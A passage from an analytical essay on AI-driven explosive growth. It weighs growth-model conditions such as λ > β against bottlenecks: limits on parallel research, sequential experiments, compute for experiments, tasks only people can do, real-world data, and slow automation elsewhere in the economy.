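In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph combined limits of this kind to estimate how large a three-month training run could be. They found that moving data would start to waste a lot of computing power in runs above about 10^28 arithmetic operations, and that runs above about 10^31 would be impossible. The lower figure was about a hundred times the largest run at the time, and they expected laboratories to reach it in about three years if growth continued at the same rate. They also thought larger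 batches or models with fewer, wider layers might allow much larger runs.

The more often the parts of an integrated system share intermediate results, the closer together they have to be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart takes about 10 milliseconds. If the two centres exchange results once in each of a million training steps, they spend less than three hours waiting for signals. If they instead split every layer of a 100-layer model between them and exchange results at each layer, once on the way forward and once on the way back, they wait for 23 days over the same million steps.

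Trammell and Korinek can point out that engineers have kept easing these limits. Graphics processors do many calculations side by side, and ever larger chips keep more of the cube in one place. Engineers have also connected more chips with fast links. Nvidia's standard H100 server joins eight chips through its fastest links, and the rack-sized system it announced in 2024 joins 72, nine times as many. However, the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months, so it grows ninefold in less than three years. For integration to keep λ high, engineers would have to keep enlarging these tightly connected groups nearly as fast as laboratories buy chips.

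Some computations would remain slow even with perfect links between processors. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the sequential nature of computation matters for how people design models and hardware. Computer scientists suspect, but haven't proved, that even an enormous number of processors can't solve some problems much faster. A system with twice as many parts running at the same speed wouldn't solve these problems much sooner.

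### A ceiling that technology can raise

*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (Trammell, 2026) extends this idea from machines to research as a whole, arguing that people can use only so much research effort at once with the tools they have. Useful research input is the scarcer of two things: raw input, such as researchers and computing power, and "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people divide research, carry out the parts together and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of a factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and Claude Code's agent teams. Better tools can raise this limit later, so it doesn't restrict progress permanently.

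A simple way to add this to the growth model is

g_A ∝ A^(−β) · min(K, P)^λ

K is research capital, P is the amount of it that current technology can use at once, and min means the smaller of the two. Suppose P rises by π% when technology becomes 1% more advanced. With a constant population, K rises by 1%. When P is the smaller of the two,

g_A ∝ A^(πλ − β)

The ceiling therefore has the same effect as multiplying λ by π. Assuming λ is greater than β, the three cases Trammell describes correspond to different values of π here.

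If π is at least 1, the ceiling rises at least as fast as research capital and never becomes the limit, so growth explodes as it would without a ceiling.

If π is below 1 but above β/λ, the ceiling rises more slowly than research capital but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so growth still explodes, but later.

If π equals β/λ, the ceiling rises just fast enough to offset the difficulty. Technology grows at a constant exponential rate, which may be much higher than before automation.

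If π is lower still, growth slows down. The table gives a numerical path for each case, assuming λ = 1, β = 0.5 and technology that initially grows by 10% a year. In every row but the first, the ceiling limits research from the start.

| Rise in the ceiling per 1% of technology | Growth after 10 years | After 18 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 20% | 100% | Infinite since year 20 |
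| 0.75% | 13% | 18% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 7% | 5% | 4% |

In the second row growth becomes infinite after 40 years, twice as long as without the ceiling.

Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. If so, the historical record provides little evidence about π, so it could rule out an explosion but not establish that one would happen. If λ/β is below 1, research on fixed inputs doesn't explode with or without a ceiling. If it is above 1, as in Forethought's central estimate for image recognition, whether growth explodes also depends on π.

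A ceiling on how much research can be done at once could slow or prevent the acceleration that Chan and colleagues forecast. They assume full automation, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then the laboratory would be running more than 350 times as many effective researchers as at the start, and Chan and colleagues assume it could use them all. If the ceiling limited research from the beginning and π were 0.85, the same acceleration would take about 35 months. If π were 0.72 or lower, progress wouldn't accelerate at all.

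### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Researchers developing AI models have to work in rounds, using the results of each to decide what to try next. Trammell shows why a laboratory could not instead run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

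Extra computing power doesn't shorten a round of research. The longest step is probably the training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new model needed a three-month run that depended on the previous run's results, a laboratory could train at most four generations a year, however many researchers it had.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Laboratories could keep improving the same model after its main training run, or train more efficiently so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. They say it is unclear how far either could go. A laboratory that trains more efficiently would also have to choose how much of the gain to use for shortening the run and how much for training a better model.

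The history of the NanoGPT speedrun might show how much of AI research has to happen in sequence. *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* suggests checking how much the speedrun's improvements depended on each other. Contestants could have found independent improvements at the same time, but probably had to find dependent ones in order. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a likely example of dependence. In November 2024, a contestant added U-Net skip connections, an idea from computer vision that links distant layers of a model. The connections cut the training time from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes, and later records kept building on them.

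A chain of improvements that each depend on the one before puts a rough limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. At METR's estimate of 16 hours for each 1% improvement, the whole 31-fold speedup would have taken about 5,500 hours of work, if that rate held throughout. Suppose the longest chain had 20 improvements and each took 24 hours. The project would then have lasted at least 480 hours, so on average no more than about 11 people could have been usefully at work at any time. With a chain of only five improvements, the limit would be about 46 people. In either case, faster researchers could still finish sooner by shortening each step.

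### Coordinating a very large workforce

Even if no experiment had to wait for another, a million AI researchers would still need to make different plans, learn from each other's results, choose which directions to pursue and combine their work. Trammell expects automation to cause a one-time jump in how many researchers can be used productively, but this would only delay reaching the limit on their number.

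In the earlier example, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and 10% initial growth, a ceiling could limit the laboratory to using ten times its initial research capital at first. If the ceiling rises by 0.5% for each 1% improvement in technology, research capital reaches it after 18 years, when technology is 100 times as advanced. Growth has by then risen to 100% a year, and it stays there. If the ceiling doesn't rise at all, growth peaks at 32% after about 14 years and falls to half that in the next six. In both cases, the economy would change enormously before the ceiling limited research.

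But automation would also greatly increase the number of researchers who need coordinating. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million researchers assumes that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens. They base the 500,000 on how many tokens AI models used in attempts at AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

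If a company's research workforce grew 10,000-fold but the company could use only 100 times as many researchers as before, 99% of the new workforce would add nothing. With λ = 0.5, progress would be 10 times as fast instead of 100 times. Errors in estimating the workforce would also affect the forecast of progress much less, because going from 20 million to 200 million researchers wouldn't help until coordination improved.

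Chan and colleagues also argue that adding researchers could speed up progress a lot, because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or they worked a tenth as fast. This shows that research labour matters now, but adding researchers needn't have as large an effect as removing them. Suppose a laboratory has exactly as many researchers as it can use. With λ = 0.5, losing nine tenths of them would cut progress to less than a third of its current speed, but hiring ten times as many would change nothing. Making the existing researchers ten times faster might still help by shortening the time they spend thinking between experiments.

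### Economic models with a ceiling on growth

In fully endogenous growth models, technology can keep growing exponentially even if the number of researchers stays the same. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* (Trammell, 2025) discusses a group of these models developed to explain why growth didn't speed up as research effort multiplied. In these models, research can create new products or make existing ones cheaper to produce. As the population grows, inventors create more products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays the same. A larger population therefore enjoys more variety, but the efficiency of producing each product grows no faster than before.

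On this view, the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured isn't decisive evidence that ideas get harder to find throughout the economy. Trammell reports an objection by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that when a product becomes too hard to improve, people could replace it with a new one. Each product would then get harder to improve, but there would always be new products that were easy to improve. Trammell guesses that rising difficulty explains most of the long decline but not all of it. If he is right, estimates of β that attribute the whole decline to rising difficulty are somewhat too high.

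He also found that almost all of these models have the absurd implication that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough, because researchers would be concentrated on ever fewer products. The exception is a 1998 model by the economist Alwyn Young, in which adding researchers to one product has severely diminishing returns. In Trammell's summary, progress in Young's model depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, this means that going from a million researchers to a trillion would speed up progress by only about a quarter.

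That function still rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Trammell also considers an extreme case with a fixed maximum. We can write this as

g_A = f(L)

where f rises with the number of researchers L but never exceeds some maximum growth rate. λ is then no longer constant. For example, suppose f(L) is the maximum multiplied by L/(L + 1), with L measured in units of the number of researchers needed to reach half the maximum. λ is 0.5 at one unit, 0.1 at nine units and 0.01 at 99.

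Output growth could still accelerate if machines also replaced people in production. Suppose the stock of robots grows by 10% a year because robots build more robots, and research can raise their efficiency by at most 2% a year. The stock would grow by about 20% a year after 35 years and 40% after 70. Growth would keep rising, but output would never become infinite.

Trammell thinks it less plausible that entrepreneurs' need for separate patents or trade secrets has spread research over too many products and wasted most of it. If it has, automated researchers that coordinated well could bring extremely fast growth, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than the human researchers of earlier generations. Copies that all work towards the same goal might achieve this gain just as easily as an integrated system.

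To let technology raise the ceiling on growth, we can write

g_A = h(A) · f(K)

where f has a maximum, as before, and h measures how far technology raises or lowers it. Once research capital is plentiful, f barely changes and growth depends almost entirely on h. If h is constant, growth levels off at a fixed rate, as in the case Trammell considers. If h rises in proportion to some power of A, growth explodes even though extra capital adds almost nothing. If h falls, growth slows down.

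The model with parallelization technology gives the same result. When the ceiling limits research, growth is proportional to A^(πλ−β), which plays the same role as h(A). λ still matters because it determines how much research speeds up when better technology lets a laboratory use more capital.

### How a high λ and a ceiling can both hold

Trammell and Korinek argued in 2025 that λ might be higher for automated research than for people, and Trammell argued in 2026 that there is a limit to how much research can be done at any given moment. These arguments are compatible because large integrated systems could have a higher λ than groups of people over a wide range of sizes, and λ could still fall towards zero beyond that range until better technology extends it.

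An integrated system is also a kind of parallelization technology, because its shared memory and fast links let more computing power work on the same project. The hardware limits on such a system therefore help determine π. If engineers learn to build larger systems as quickly as research capital grows, integration keeps communication from becoming the limit, but experiments that must run one after another could still limit research.

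Suppose, for example, that integration gives automated research a λ of 0.9 and that β is 0.6. Growth accelerates as long as the laboratory can use all its capital. If the ceiling starts ten times as high as research capital and π is 0.5, the acceleration lasts until technology is 100 times as advanced and growing about four times as fast as at the start. After that, the ceiling reduces the effective λ to 0.45, which is below β, so growth slows. Someone who correctly measured λ as 0.9 during the acceleration would be wrong to conclude that growth was going to explode.

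A higher λ would still make an explosion more likely. If β is 0.6, π has to be above 0.67 when λ is 0.9, but only above 0.5 when λ is 1.2. So the case for larger systems still matters if research has a ceiling, but it also needs evidence about how quickly the ceiling rises.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Trammell, also allow the returns to research to change over time. They expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", because AI will help much more with some parts of model training than with others. For example, if a program already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, however quickly it finds the improvements. Progress could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it, but they think even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

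Trammell's proposed test with growing teams of agents could help estimate π if researchers repeated it with successive generations of technology. If the largest useful team became five times as large when technology became ten times as advanced, π would be about 0.7.

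## Inputs that a larger AI system does not supply

A laboratory needs some things that more thinking by AI researchers can't replace, such as chips for experiments and evidence of how products work in practice. λ describes the effect of increasing all inputs together, but automation might multiply only AI labour (the work that AI researchers do).

Let s be the percentage by which total research input rises when AI labour rises by 1% and nothing else changes. If AI labour grows in proportion to technology, growth explodes only if

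λ · s > β

If s stays at 0.5, for example, λ has to be more than twice β. A constant s therefore makes the threshold harder to reach, much as a slowly rising ceiling on parallel work does, but a higher λ still helps. If s falls to zero as AI labour becomes plentiful, no λ is high enough to reach the threshold.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks that are gross complements, so neglected tasks hold back the rest. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its output on them per unit of computing power. The model holds the number of human researchers and the number of chips fixed.

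Suppose L people work on research and h is the share of tasks that only they can do. Even with unlimited computing power, research input can't exceed

L / h^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research input at most sixfold. AI that can do 90% raises it at most about 370-fold, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. With λ at 0.5, the sixfold increase would make progress 2.4 times as fast, compared with 5 times at a λ of 0.9. A higher λ makes the gain larger, but progress can't keep accelerating unless h keeps shrinking.

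Automating more tasks isn't enough either, because it spreads the same chips over more work. If efficiency doesn't improve, the number of automated researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find. Explosive growth therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1. The efficiency return, taken from Eth and Davidson, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability return is the number of times the same increase in effort doubles the limit that human-only tasks place on research.

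To estimate them, Tadepalli compares recent progress with the growth of staff at leading laboratories, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to his weighted average of four estimates. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete in half of attempts, where length is the working time a human would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people.

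| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Growth explodes in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which holds in 80% of the simulations.

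λ multiplies both returns, so an automated λ 20% higher than the human one would raise each by 20%. At the central estimates, λ could fall by only about 6% before the efficiency condition failed. At the bottom of the efficiency interval, it would have to be 2.2 times as high as for people. Larger systems could therefore decide the outcome in this model, but only if AI keeps taking over tasks. If it stops, the capability return is zero, whatever the value of λ.

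A larger system adds to capability in this sense only if it can do new tasks. In the model, doing old tasks better counts as efficiency. The capability estimate relies on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks above one hour would lower the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most research, and a computer can score them.

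AI does not have to do every task for growth to explode, which is the best reply to the worry about human-only tasks. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, and growth can still explode if their share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues think this is possible, but say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

### Computing power for experiments

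Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run automated researchers. It leaves out the computing power for training new models and for experiments, which could limit research even if AI did all the thinking.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily laboratories can replace experiments with research labour. It uses data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. The second is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

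The estimates differ because they measure experiments differently. The first counts computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if it could replace labour. The second counts experiments near the size of the leading models. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a leading model needs a hundred times as much, one full-size experiment costs ten times more. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but laboratories still spent a larger share of their budgets on them, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them.

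With the number of chips fixed, the condition for explosive growth is still λ > β if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that growth explodes only if β is negative, regardless of λ. But if β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which they find implausible.

An elasticity just below 1 would still allow a very large acceleration. The table shows how much total research input rises when AI labour grows and computing power for experiments stays fixed, if both initially matter equally.

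| Elasticity | 10 times the AI labour | 100 times | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | about 300 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu themselves get the value 0.89 when they calculate computing prices another way and count all computing power. They describe it as similar to their main result, although that result is above 1. At 0.89, the need for experiments would eventually stop an explosion, but research input could first grow about 300-fold.

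The data, only 27 observations, are too weak to show which of these cases is right. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, far more than a third of what training took. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time could. On the other hand, if the first estimate were right, allowing for the size of leading models shouldn't have changed it so much.

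Making AI systems larger also makes each full-size experiment more expensive. If such experiments are essential, a laboratory that spends its growing budget on ever larger systems may never be able to run more of them, whereas one that keeps its systems the same size can run more as it buys chips.

Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments instead. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and that more research might improve these predictions. If an experiment a thousandth of the size became as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many, but that would be a one-time gain. To avoid the limit permanently, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

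Training could also need more chips because better algorithms might achieve much less if training runs stopped growing. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on the scale of training account for a factor of 2,700, and the other changes for a factor of only about 2.6. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have had a reason to look for different ones.

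A shortage of chips could prevent an explosion driven by software alone, even if λ is high. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growing output also pays for more capital, which could include chips for experiments. In that case, a shortage is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent it, unless the experiments' need for chips grows as fast as the supply.

### What laboratories spend on AI labour

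If laboratories divide their research budgets efficiently, s equals the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule but have no data on the share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so s is probably rising fast.

Older data suggest that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. To meet the threshold of 15% more research effort per point, laboratories would therefore have to spend at least half of their research budgets on AI labour, and perhaps all of it. If λ were twice as high, between a quarter and a half would be enough.

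Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% for the actual gain per point may be too high. They derived it from Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive, and from a 16-point rise in the index between the models compared. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure were twofold, the gain per point would be about 4%. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose". These two don't think the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

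### Information that comes from use

Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may also need information that only economic activity generates. Economists call learning from such activity "learning by doing". In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If an economy could learn only by doing, its labour productivity would grow about half as fast as its population in the long run. With a constant population, growth would fall towards zero, however large the economy's AI systems were.

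In practice, research and experience probably work together. Suppose useful information rises by δ% when output rises by 1%, and research can't advance without more of it. With a constant population, output grows in proportion to technology, so growth explodes only if

δ · λ > β

If δ is 1, this is the original condition, because research capital also grows in step with output. But engineers probably learn less from the ten-thousandth aircraft than from the tenth, so δ may be lower and the threshold for λ higher. A shortage of information would also reduce the initial burst of growth, because moving chips into research doesn't show how products perform before people have built and used them.

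Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. How serious this shortage is depends on the field. In mathematics and programming, models can already produce their own attempts and learn from those that succeed. Fields such as biology may depend more on real-world evidence, which can be unreliable, slow to collect or expensive.

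Cunningham and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much AI progress depends on data. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better selection of training text. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the data they have, so data needn't become a bottleneck.

Even if information is scarce, AI can help produce it by designing experiments, instead of waiting for accidents and complaints, and by building the practice environments in which models learn. An integrated system could also combine evidence from thousands of factories or hospitals, although copies that share their records could do much of this. As AI raises output, people and machines generate more data, which can improve AI further. This feedback seems weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and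 colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

The need for real-world information is therefore more likely to delay the effect of a high λ than to remove it. It would remove the effect only if researchers stopped learning anything useful from further economic activity.

### Slow work in the rest of the economy

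The economy's output pays for research capital, so slow work outside research can also hold research back. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks that limit total output "weak links".

They find that American growth has depended on handing more tasks to machines, because machines improve much faster than people do. If firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950, nearly all productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving at the same pace, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall output.

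Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which AI gradually automates both production and research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5% a year or more. But output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. The acceleration adds an average of about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the first 20 years and 0.7 over the next 20.

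If machines eventually take over enough of the tasks, output becomes infinite in finite time. If people must always do a few of them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Output per person is very similar in both cases for the first 75 years. Weak links therefore make λ irrelevant in the long run only if some tasks can never be automated. Otherwise they delay the explosion, possibly by several generations.

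In the growth model, weak links raise β, because improving a task that machines already do cheaply adds little to what each worker can produce. A larger research system could make such improvements faster without bringing the economy much closer to explosive growth.

The simulated dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their results very preliminary and warn that the numbers will change. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, and they describe this as the weakest part of their work.

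Automation could also spread faster than it has in the past. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* accepts that adding more AI workers to the same tasks raises output less and less, but finds that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. Simulations by Davidson and colleagues support this finding. Larger systems would help most if they could take over tasks that smaller ones can't do, because this would remove weak links as well as speed up research.

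AI research might also escape some of these delays, because laboratories can use better software almost immediately. But larger systems need data centres, which need land, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.
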